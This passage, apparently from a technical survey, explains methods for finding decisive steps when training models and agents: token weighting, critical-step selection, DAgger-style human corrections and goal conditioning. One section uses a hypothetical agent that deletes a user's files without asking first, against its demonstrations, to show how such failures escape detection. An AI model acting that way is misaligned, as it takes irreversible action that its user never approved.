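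Suppose a model is learning to summarize a post by a man who lent his sister money. At one point it gives "big" and "large" a probability of one half each, and at another it does the same with "lent" and "borrowed". Its loss is 0.69 nats in both places, but only the choice between "lent" and "borrowed" can make the summary false. A better model can bring the loss there close to zero, because the post makes clear who lent the money. The loss on "big" and "large" will remain, because the post doesn't determine which word the summary's writer will choose.

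Stiennon and colleagues addressed this by adding human judgments. They had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a second model to predict the choices, and then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score well with that model. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Greater length explains part of the advantage. Each score also covered a whole summary, so it didn't show which words had raised or lowered it.

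### Scoring tokens against a reference model

*Token selection* is an attempt to find those words within ordinary training. The model still reads the whole text, but each token gets a loss weight of one or zero, so only some count toward the loss.

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) first trained TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, in the ordinary way on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They tracked its loss on about 320,000 individual tokens it had not trained on. The loss fell notably on only 26% of them. It was already low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. Most of the training effort therefore went into tokens that the model had already learned or was not going to learn.

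To find the useful tokens, the team trained a *reference model* on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. They then scored each token by its *excess loss*, the learner's loss minus the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_i) = \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(x_i)$$

In the summary example, a good reference model would have a loss of 0.69 on "big" and nearly zero on "lent". If the learner has a loss of 0.69 on both, subtracting the reference loss leaves an excess loss of zero for "big" and about 0.69 for "lent", so the learner trains on "lent". The subtraction removes the part of the loss that no model can avoid.

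Lin and colleagues trained the small model on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss, and a model with 7 billion parameters on the top 70%. Across nine sets of mathematics and science questions, the small model averaged 21.6% accuracy when trained on every token of the same web pages and 38.1% when trained on only the selected tokens. The larger model's average rose from 55.8% to 66.2%. During training, lower loss on the selected tokens was associated with better answers, and lower loss on the rejected tokens with worse ones.

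Much of the gain probably came from the reference model's training data. When the team trained the reference model on the same web pages as the learner, without the high-quality mathematics, selection raised accuracy by at most 3.3 points. Scores from a reference model trained on that mathematics carried information about good mathematical text that the baseline never received. *ssToken* (2025), a later method for fine-tuning, credits such reference models with substantial improvements but calls for more practical and flexible approaches.

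Excess loss also measures how much the learner could still learn about a token, not how much depends on it. A minus sign that a whole solution depends on gets a low score if the reference model predicts it no better than the learner does. An unimportant technical term can get a high score because it is rare and the learner hasn't learned to predict it well yet.

### Uncertain tokens in reinforcement learning

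Models that reason step by step usually go through a further stage of training on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. In a common version, each solution's reward is 1 or 0, and the update for every token in it is multiplied by

$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

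where the mean and standard deviation cover all the solutions to that problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, this number is 1.73 for every token of a correct solution and −0.58 for every token of a wrong one. A comma gets the same credit as the step that decided the answer.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba asked in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* whether all those tokens are needed. They measured the model's uncertainty at each token by its entropy:

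$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. The entropy is zero if the model is certain and 0.69 nats if two tokens are equally likely. Of a million tokens in solutions written by Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, about half had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of an argument. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The team calls the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens*.

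They then trained models on only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each batch and compared them with models trained on all tokens. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model size | Six math benchmarks, all tokens → top fifth | AIME 2025 only, all tokens → top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7 → 54.2 | 25.4 → 26.3 |
| 14 billion | 61.4 → 64.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 |
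| 32 billion | 66.6 → 70.7 | 45.6 → 56.7 |

The AIME 2025 competition set has 30 problems, so the largest gain is about three more problems solved. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other four fifths of the tokens instead made it much worse.

Leaving out the most predictable half of the tokens should change little, because when a model is almost certain of a token and writes it, the update for that token is close to zero. This does not explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the top fifth of tokens kept the models' attempts more varied, since overall entropy was lower when they used a tenth, half or all of the tokens. The models' solutions also became longer, by about 1,400 tokens on average for the largest model. Selection may therefore have helped by preserving exploration, whether or not the selected tokens were the decisive ones.

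Later work gives reasons to doubt that they were. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) marked the tokens used to plan a solution and found that most of them had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of all high-entropy tokens were among these. The rest often reflected a choice of phrasing. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the most uncertain 1% of tokens were mainly line breaks and routine terms such as "sqrt", while words such as "wait" and "but" were among the tokens the model had given the lowest probability. This paper's list of uncertain tokens may differ from Wang and colleagues' list partly because they averaged each word's entropy over all its uses.

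Low entropy doesn't prove that a token is unimportant, either. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the same reasoning words can have high or low entropy depending on the sentence around them, so an entropy cutoff discards some of the words it is meant to keep. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) broadly agrees that uncertain tokens mark the forks, but notes that some low-entropy tokens are confident mistakes, such as a wrong minus sign in a formula.

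The gain doesn't extend to every kind of model. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared training on uncertain tokens with training on randomly chosen ones, in three runs each. Uncertain tokens were consistently better for text-only models. For models that also take images, they were about as good as random ones and did not consistently beat training on all tokens. Concentrating on a few tokens can also make training unstable. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) notes that uncertain positions often hold improbable tokens, and that giving those too much weight makes the updates noisy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which ranks tokens by how widely the model's attention spreads over the earlier text, warns that a run can collapse even when the selected tokens carry useful information.

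Lin and colleagues regard tokens that stay hard to predict as noise, while Wang and colleagues train on the most uncertain ones. Both can be right, because the first method trains by imitation and the second uses rewards. If a recording shows one of two equally likely choices, imitating it teaches the model nothing about which was better. With rewards, the model makes some attempts with each choice, and their results can be compared. This is what we would expect if the fourth explanation is correct.

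### Letting a stronger model choose the steps

An agent that searches the web or operates software works in steps, each with some reasoning and an action. A run has far fewer steps than tokens, and a capable model can read the whole record and point out the important steps. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o read successful expert runs and mark at most 30% of the steps in each as critical. They define critical steps much as Kumar and colleagues defined critical states, as those that need a precise decision while others leave room for variation. GPT-4o looked for steps where the expert made a plan, noticed key information, took a pivotal action or corrected an earlier mistake.

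The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on the marked steps. The unmarked steps stayed in the model's input but did not count toward the loss. Ten environments, including online shopping, household tasks and word games, appeared in the training data, and four others did not.

| Steps that count in the loss | Average score, familiar environments | Average score, new environments |
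|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| 30% marked by GPT-4o | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| 30% at random | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30% from the unmarked steps | 56.2 | 29.9 |
| 30% with the highest perplexity | 53.2 | 22.1 |

Training on a random 30% of the steps worked almost as well as training on all of them in familiar environments and slightly better in new ones, so most of what the full runs contained was redundant. Selecting steps with GPT-4o scored 6 points higher than selecting them at random in familiar environments, but only 0.3 points higher in new ones. With only 10% of the steps, this advantage fell to 0.3 points in familiar environments but rose to 2.1 in new ones.

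Even the 5.4-point lead over full runs depends on fairly few episodes. More than 40% of it came from two of the ten environments, a movie database and the game Wordle. Scores there move in steps of five and four points respectively, which suggests 20 and 25 test episodes, so the lead in those two environments would be about five episodes.

Perplexity, which rises with the model's average log loss on a step, was the worst guide. Chen and colleagues explain that a step can be hard for the model to predict because it matters or merely because the expert has an unusual way of doing things. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' driving experiment, putting extra weight on the policy's own errors produced the worst policy. Excess loss gets around this problem because pure quirks are also hard for a good reference model to predict.

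Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4o's choices of critical steps in two ways. First, they restarted the untrained model just after each critical step, which raised its score from 54.8 to 76.4 in BabyAI, a game of following instructions in a grid world, and from 18 to 44 in a maze. But an agent that starts partway through a successful run should do better whichever step it starts after. Second, they estimated the value of each expert action by letting an agent continue from it five times, and marked the steps where the estimated value jumped. Training on these steps gave almost the same scores as training on GPT-4o's choices in the two environments tested.

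That second method comes closer to measuring what a step is worth, but it takes a lot of computation. Continuing once from every step of a 25-step run takes 325 steps, so 2,000 runs need 650,000. With five continuations from each step, they need over 3 million. Asking a model takes much less computation, but it works well only if the model is good enough. When Llama-3.1-70B did the marking instead of GPT-4o, the BabyAI score fell from 78.9 to 67.2.

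### Steps that turn failure into success

All of these runs had succeeded. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) points out that an agent that imitates them learns that the expert's action was right but not why it was better than the alternatives. Failed runs contain some of that information, though most of their steps are sound. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 20 failed runs by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes.

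Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for the step at which a failed run could still have succeeded. Their method, which they describe in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, works as follows:

1. An agent attempts tasks with known answers, and the researchers keep the failed runs.
2. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
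3. Claude also grades every action from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scored below 0.45 and at least one alternative scored above 0.65.
4. The researchers substitute each high-scoring alternative and let the original agent carry on to the end without further help.
5. If the agent now gets the right answer, the alternative and the original action form a training pair.

The agent trains on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of the better action relative to the worse one. Step 4 also filters out advice that only the stronger model could carry out, because the weaker agent has to finish the task itself.

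The agent, a model with 8 billion parameters, had already been trained on successful runs. Training on the new pairs raised its score from 35.9% to 49.5% on 103 questions from GAIA, a test of web research and multi-step reasoning. It answered about 14 more questions correctly and scored slightly above GPT-4.1's 45.6%. On a second research test with 100 tasks, its score rose from 23 to 29. The strongest competing method, which compares steps of successful and failed runs, scored 44.6% on GAIA and 24 on the second test. DPO on whole runs scored only 38.9% and 22, probably because it penalizes the good steps in a failed run along with the bad ones.

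The researchers also removed each of the two filters in turn:

| Filter | Training pairs | GAIA score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's grades only | 4,126 | 43.6% |
| Changed outcome only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Both | 671 | 49.5% |

Leaving out Claude's grades lowered the score by only about one question out of 103, so the grades were useful mainly for saving work. Leaving out the check on outcomes lowered it by six questions, even though doing so provided six times as many pairs. Most of the alternatives that Claude graded as clear improvements apparently did not rescue the run. Li, Zeng and colleagues say their method needs supervision at only 16% of the steps. That is also the ratio of 671 to 4,126, so the figure may describe the share of candidate pairs that passed the check.

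A changed outcome doesn't prove that a step was critical, because the agent's behavior varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose that at some point in a failed run the agent still has a 20% chance of succeeding, whatever it does next. If the researchers try five alternatives, at least one will succeed 67% of the time, and the step will wrongly look critical. Repeating the original action several times from the same point would expose such cases, but the procedure compares the alternatives with a single failed run. The training evidently worked despite the noise from pairs whose outcomes differed only by luck.

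The same idea applies within a single answer. DPO normally penalizes every token of a rejected answer, including the correct parts. *GAW-PO* (2026) computes a separate weight for each token, and in its examples the largest weights tend to fall near where the rejected answer first goes wrong. For example, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is an error. Weighting tokens by rarity could not distinguish these two uses, since the word is the same.

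Extra training on important steps has also been used in larger systems. *AREX* (2026) describes two research agents trained more on steps that uncover key evidence or correct a wrong line of inquiry. The larger has 122 billion parameters.

### An agent that should ask before deleting

Engineers can judge a step's importance by asking a capable model, measuring the learner's uncertainty, or checking whether another action changes the outcome. They could apply these tests to an agent that a user has asked to clear old drafts out of a folder. In the demonstrations, the operator always shows the user a list and asks before deleting anything, but the trained agent usually deletes immediately.

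| Choice the agent faces | A model's judgment | The learner's uncertainty | A changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sort the files by date or by name (50% each) | Unimportant | Important: 0.69 nats | Unimportant |
| Whether to write out a plan first | Probably important | Depends on the agent | Unimportant if it would do the same without one |
| Whether to delete (98%) or ask (2%) | Important | Unimportant: 0.10 nats | Important only if the folder holds a file the user needs |

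The uncertainty test misses the decisive action because the agent is confidently wrong. Its entropy is 0.10 nats, far below the 0.672 that marked the top fifth of tokens in Wang and colleagues' measurements. Perplexity would catch the action, because the agent gives asking a probability of 2% and so its loss is 3.9 nats when the demonstrator asks. But perplexity would also flag every unusual phrase in the demonstrator's question.

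The result of the outcome test depends on which folders the agent gets. If 1 folder in 20 contains a draft that the user still needs, asking before deleting changes the outcome only in that folder. A method that starts from failed runs would find the step only there, and only if the scoring program checks that the needed file survives. If the program checks only that the old drafts are gone, asking never improves the score and may even count as a failure when nobody is there to answer. The researchers also need a copy of the folder to rerun the choice, because the agent can't try again after a real deletion.

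Reinforcement learning would have the same difficulty. If an agent asks 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of including one in which it asks, so most groups would have no careful attempt to compare with the others. A capable model could use the knowledge that people regret deleting files to mark the step without seeing any harm done. The model's judgment is the most useful of the three here, even though it was the weaker filter in Li, Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

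Rewards alone can improve an agent when its tasks usually fail unless it asks a question. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models on simulated household tasks whose instructions left out details, such as where an object should go. The agent could ask up to eight questions. An agent with 5 million parameters, trained by imitation with equal weight on every token of the expert's responses, solved about half of the validation tasks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 93.3% without anyone marking the questions as important. On separate test tasks, the trained agents averaged 74.4%, compared with 67.9% for the much larger model that had supplied the demonstrations. The study doesn't establish how much of the gain came from asking better questions, since the agents also had to carry out the tasks.

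### How often uncertainty and outcomes disagree

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement directly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents and intervened in four ways at every step except the last. The agent either reflected on its goal, received a critic's feedback, took an action chosen by a stronger model, or read advice based on past failures, and then continued to the end. This gave about 82,000 continuations, each showing how an intervention at one step changed the final score.

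On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, uncertainty predicted fairly well which runs would fail. A classifier that used 14 measures of uncertainty ranked a failed run above a successful one up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Uncertainty was much less useful for predicting where help would make a difference. For advice based on past failures, the best single measure had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit across the steps of a failed run. Every measure's correlation had the wrong sign in at least a quarter of the runs. Random variation in how the agent continued would also lower these correlations, so uncertainty may be somewhat more informative than they suggest.

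The best of the 14 measures was the probability the agent gave when asked whether its own step was correct. For one of the agents, this measure was among the worst at detecting failed runs, so an engineer who selected measures by how well they detect failed runs would not have chosen it.

The researchers then trained a monitor to predict the benefit of intervening from all 14 measures together. It improved the agents' scores by an average of 7.8 points across three benchmarks and usually did better than methods that intervene when uncertainty is high. The monitor also had to avoid intervening in most successful runs, because on AppWorld, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score with every kind of help.

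The steps within a run ranked very differently by benefit under the four kinds of help, with correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19 between the rankings. A stronger model's action might rescue the run at a step where a reminder of the goal would do nothing. How much a step matters therefore depends partly on what the agent could do differently there, which a label on the step alone doesn't capture.

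## Do human corrections teach what demonstrations leave out?

A *correction* is an action that a human supplies in a situation the learner itself has reached. It can show the learner how to recover from a mistake, which a flawless demonstration cannot. The timing of a correction may also show which actions matter.

### DAgger

The best-known way to collect corrections is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

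1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

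Plain cloning can add a cost of up to *T*²ε over *T* steps, because errors compound. With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy that satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

*J* is total cost, and ε_*N* is the lowest error rate any single policy can achieve on the situations collected over *N* rounds. *u* is again the most one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The last term doesn't grow with the length of the episode. With 1,200 steps, an error rate of one in 10,000 and a *u* of 1, cloning's bound is 144, while the part of DAgger's bound that grows with episode length is 0.12.

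The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. The bound still treats a detour and a missing pour alike, because it uses the same worst-case *u* for every mistake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the bound assumes some policy can achieve a low error in the situations the learner visits, and that it gives no guarantee about performance with limited data.

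Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. A policy trained to imitate the expert's recorded play often got stuck against obstacles instead of jumping over them. The expert always jumped from well before an obstacle, so the recordings included plenty of jumps but none from right next to one, and adding more recordings did not help. With DAgger, Mario got stuck, the expert labeled those situations, and later policies learned to jump out of them. The best version covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units of distance per stage. Extra demonstrations also failed to help in a kart-racing game, because the expert's laps were all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track.

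These results favor the second explanation, since the learner needed examples from places the expert never went. But DAgger also makes the decisive action more common in the training data. A demonstrator pours once, and the bucket is empty. If the learner stands at a good ledge with a full bucket for ten seconds, the expert can label all 200 steps "pour". The longer the learner fails to act, the more of these examples it gets. In the Mario experiment, the early rounds produced so many examples of Mario stuck in one place that the researchers suspected these examples were crowding out more varied data.

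### Taking over instead of labeling

A person can rarely label every step in practice. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that a 30-second robot task at 20 commands a second would need 600 labels per attempt. People also find it hard to name the right command without controlling the arm. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary, and only the steps under human control become training data.

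Mandlekar and colleagues observed that people tend to take over where a task needs a precise sequence of actions, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine. The takeovers therefore mark the difficult steps, and nobody has to label them separately. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, draws half of each training batch from steps under human control and half from the rest. If the person controlled 10% of the steps, each of those steps counts nine times as much in training as each of the others.

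They tested this on two simulated tasks, starting from 30 demonstrations. Every method that added data used about the same number of extra human-controlled steps.

| Data added to the 30 demonstrations | Threading a rod through a ring | Making coffee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Interventions only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Interventions and the robot's own steps, unweighted | 74.7% | not tested |
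| Interventions and the robot's own steps, weighted | 87.3% | 87.5% |

In the threading task, corrections were no better than ordinary demonstrations until the researchers weighted them. Weighting alone does not explain the gain, because interventions also made up about half of HG-DAgger's final training data. The robot's own steps seem to have helped too, and Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that they keep the new policy close to the old one, so it still reaches the situations that the corrections cover.

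Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also used the moments before a takeover, when the robot was probably going wrong. Their system, Sirius, gives interventions half of the total weight and the 15 steps before each takeover none. Those 15 steps correspond to their operator's reaction time of about two seconds. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other steps get what is left. For example:

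| Kind of step | Share of the data | Share of the weight | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot acting alone | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Human intervention | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Sirius improved success by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over the best earlier methods. The policy did best when interventions received half of the weight. In one task with more than 3,000 attempts and another with more than 1,600, a policy trained on only the 500 attempts with the most interventions did at least as well as one trained on all the data. The real-robot results come from one training run per method, and each task had only one operator.

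Later work confirms that corrections cluster in particular parts of a task. In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), people were in control for 7.8% to 12.5% of each correction run. When two robots laid a tablecloth, 72% of the correction came while they were spreading it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) argues that the timing of a correction can also hint at what the person wants.

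### Corrections in current robots

Recent systems combine corrections with information about outcomes. According to Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, getting a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the company's method, Recap, in *π*0.6*. People mark each of the robot's attempts as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. Training then labels each action "Advantage: positive" if it improved this estimate by enough, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is working, it is given the positive label as an input so that it produces the kind of action that went with progress in training.

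Compared with a version trained without the robot's own attempts, Recap more than doubled the number of espressos successfully made per hour and the number of varied laundry items successfully folded per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours straight.

It is unclear how much the corrections contributed. For assembling boxes, the robot made 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds, and the final policy completed twice as many boxes per hour. But the robot also got better at folding T-shirts and shorts without corrections. In a stricter test, a folded shirt counted only if its collar faced up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. Two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections raised success to 97%. Amin and colleagues use corrections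 mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. They say corrections are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over is disruptive and doesn't improve subtler qualities such as speed.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) followed in April, a single general model that performs many dexterous tasks as well as models fine-tuned for each one.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested more directly whether emphasizing corrections helps with the hard part of a task. They used reinforcement learning and added a bonus reward to every step under human control. The bonus does not raise the estimated value of earlier steps, because otherwise the robot could learn to value the situations that made someone take over. In one task, a two-armed robot had to pick up a bottle and push it into the side pocket of a backpack. The robot got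 much better at picking up the bottle with or without the bonus, but it completed the task in half its attempts with the bonus and in none of 30 without it. In another task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, the bonus raised success from 3 in 10 attempts to 7 in 10. The runs with the bonus also needed less human control. These are small tests, but in both the bonus helped most with the final, decisive action.

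Engineers can also create difficult situations instead of waiting for them. *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in the October 2026 MetaFine competition, which covered five fine-grained tasks for a simulated robot arm. When a policy failed, an expert program took over from the state the policy had reached and recorded how to finish the task. The team also set up failures, such as a grasp on the wrong part of a bottle, and recorded the recovery. They left the actions that created the failure out of the training data, much as Sirius excludes the steps before a takeover.

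In the block-sorting task, the gripper sometimes closed on nothing when blocks stood close together. After the team added recoveries from these empty grasps, successes in crowded scenes rose from 313 of 348 to all 348. But the team had also changed how the expert approached the blocks, and they acknowledge that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of either change. Fixing one failure also sometimes weakened other skills. Earlier versions of the bottle policy got better at grasping the body but worse at grasping the cap.

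### When people step in too late or not at all

A human takeover is better evidence that a robot has been making poor progress than that its latest action was bad. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise simulated robots on three tasks. When someone took over, the robot's latest action was about as good, relative to the best one available, as at other times, but the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground over the preceding steps. This may be partly because the participants' role was to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. A rule based on stalled progress flagged 61% of the steps at which people were intervening, but people were intervening at only 17.5% of the steps it flagged.

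The corrections were often poor. On average, the robot needed about three times as many steps to finish after a corrective action as after the best action, and about twice as many after an action from an ordinary demonstration. In 30% of takeovers, it ended up further from its goal. The researchers judged the corrections against a trained reference policy, so a person with a different but workable strategy could score badly. Even so, the results cast doubt on Recap's practice of labeling every correction as positive.

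When a person takes over only after a mistake, the policy learns to recover from the mistake rather than avoid it. For example, if someone takes over after a gripper closes beside a ball, the policy learns how to try again. Learning to retry is still useful for grasping a ball, but it is too late to try again once an agent has deleted a file.

Some omissions give a supervisor no reason to step in. A robot arm that never starts is easy to notice, but until the waterfall agent throws the snowball, it looks much like a player still choosing a ledge. The agent that deletes old drafts without asking is even harder to catch, because usually nothing goes wrong.

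In DAgger's original form, the expert labels every situation, so correction doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The situation just before the deletion would be labeled "ask first". Having the expert take over only when necessary saves most of that work, but then someone has to notice the problem. Marking outcomes can restore some of the lost protection, as with the shirt collar, if the person marking them checks for the missing step.

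Supervision also takes more time than the corrections. If people are in control for about 10% of each run, an hour of corrections requires ten hours of supervision. Some systems therefore signal when they need help. *Physical AI* describes one, ThriftyDAgger, that does so when several copies of the policy disagree or when its estimated chance of finishing the task is low. Such a system could still miss the deletion if every copy had learned to delete and the estimate did not account for lost files.

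### More data, or data at the right moment?

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) comes close to separating the value of more data from the value of its timing. Its program compares what a two-armed robot sees and plans to do with what happened in successful runs. It hands control to a person when the match is poor and takes it back when the match recovers. Tang and Zhi tested it against two alternatives on seven real tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes. Each policy started from 30 demonstrations per task, and the corrections came in two rounds.

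| Data added | Average success | Additional human control per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | none |
| Ten full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Corrections, timed by a person | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Corrections, timed by the program | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Corrections timed by the program did better than extra demonstrations on all seven tasks, with about a quarter as much recorded human control. Corrections timed by a person did worse than extra demonstrations on three of the seven. Tang and Zhi suggest that people kept control for too long, so their corrections included stretches the robot could already handle.

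The corrections differed from the earlier demonstrations in weight as well as timing. In each round, the newest corrections supplied a third of the training examples but made up less than a tenth of the recorded time, so each moment of correction counted several times as much as a moment of the earlier demonstrations. The recorded time leaves out the time people spent watching. The program might not help a robot that never starts, because successful runs also begin with an idle period.

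A cleaner test would compare three groups of policies, with the number of human-controlled steps, their weight in training, and the amount of training held equal. The first group would get more full demonstrations, the second would get human takeovers at random moments in the learner's own runs, and the third would get takeovers at moments a person chose. Comparing the first two groups would show how much it helps to collect data in situations the learner reaches itself. Comparing the second and third would show how much it helps to have a person choose when to take over. For a task like the waterfall, researchers should also count how often each policy pours, since overall success can improve only because the agent gets lost less often.

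None of these studies ran the whole test. Mandlekar and colleagues compared the first and third groups with equal numbers of human-controlled steps and found no clear advantage for unweighted corrections. *I3L* (2026) held the number of correction episodes at 100 and found that collecting them in four rounds, with retraining in between, raised success by 3.6 to 10 points over collecting them all from the first policy. This result shows that corrections help more when they address the current policy's mistakes, but the study didn't compare chosen moments with random ones.

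Teegavarapu and colleagues did include random takeovers, but with simulated supervisors. They wanted to find out which kind of simulated supervisor produced the same ranking of learning methods as corrections from real people. The best timing depended on the method. One reinforcement learning method did better with random takeovers than with takeovers triggered by bad actions, while HG-DAgger compared well with other methods when bad actions triggered the takeovers.

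## Does telling the policy its goal bring out the decisive action?

*Goal conditioning* gives a policy a description or image of the intended result as an extra input in every situation. When recordings mix many purposes, an action that is rare overall can be common among the recordings that share one purpose, and the policy can use the goal to identify which recordings to imitate.

Suppose that in general Minecraft play, 1% of players who reach a ledge with a full bucket pour there. Of those who pour, 90% end up with a waterfall. Of those who don't, 0.1% do, by pouring somewhere else. Bayes' rule then gives

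$$P(\text{waterfall} \mid \text{ledge}) = 0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.01$$

$$P(\text{pour} \mid \text{ledge, waterfall}) \approx 0.01 \times \frac{0.9}{0.01} = 0.9$$

A policy that has learned these frequencies pours 90% of the time when its goal is a waterfall, compared with 1% when it has no goal.

By the same rule, giving the policy a goal can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/p, where p is the share of recordings that reach the goal. Nearly every player in the BASALT waterfall recordings made a waterfall, so a goal input would have changed almost nothing there. A goal also may not help the policy decide when to act. If 1% of 1,200-step recordings contain a single pour, the pour's average probability is 1 in 120,000 per step, and the goal raises this to 1 in 1,200. That is no better than the earlier policy that spread the pour evenly over the episode.

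### Turn commands for a car

A camera image at a junction doesn't show which way the driver means to go. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), Codevilla, Müller and colleagues recorded two hours of human driving in the CARLA simulator. The driver pressed a button before each junction to indicate the intended turn. The trained policies then had to complete 50 routes in the same town and 50 in a new one.

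| Goal input | Success, training town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 26% |
| Arrow pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% |
| Turn command as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| Turn command selects a branch of the network | 88% | 64% |

The arrow was always accurate, but the policy that received it eventually left the road trying to take a shortcut. It had not learned to convert a direction into a series of turns. The turn commands worked much better because they applied directly to the next decision. Using them to select a branch of the network worked best, since a network can ignore an ordinary input. Some of the gain may have come from weighting, because each training batch for the policies with turn commands contained equal numbers of examples of each command.

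### Labeling recordings with what they achieved

Recordings seldom come with a stated goal, but they do show what happened. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, point out that any attempt is a successful demonstration of how to reach the state it ended in. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the current policy a goal and record its attempt.
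2. Pair each step with every later state in the attempt, as if that state had been the goal.
3. Train the policy by behavioral cloning to predict the action from the situation, the new goal and the number of steps until it was reached.
4. Repeat with the improved policy.

A single 1,200-step attempt yields about 719,000 training examples. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the recorded behavior has some chance of including every action. Then, if the policy's action probabilities are within ε of the ideal ones everywhere, its chance of reaching a goal in *T* steps is less than ε*T* below the best possible. The condition on the recorded behavior matters for the waterfall, because if the agent never pours, there is no attempt to relabel as a waterfall.

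Many of the relabeled goals are far in the future and give little information about the next action. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) proves that the information a future state gives about the current action never increases as that state gets further away. This information shrinks when different paths lead to the same result. For example, a person can put away three objects in six orders, and the final arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first.

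In a test of this effect, a perfect planner gave each policy only nearby subgoals. Cloned policies still did much worse if they had been trained on distant goals. Even when the goal was close, their actions depended less on the goal and more on the current situation. The drop in performance was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning. It was also smaller when the training mix favored nearby goals.

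The goal can also be a score. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to predict each action from recent events and the total reward still to come in the recording. When the policy is used, someone requests a high total, and the program subtracts each reward from that total as the agent earns it.

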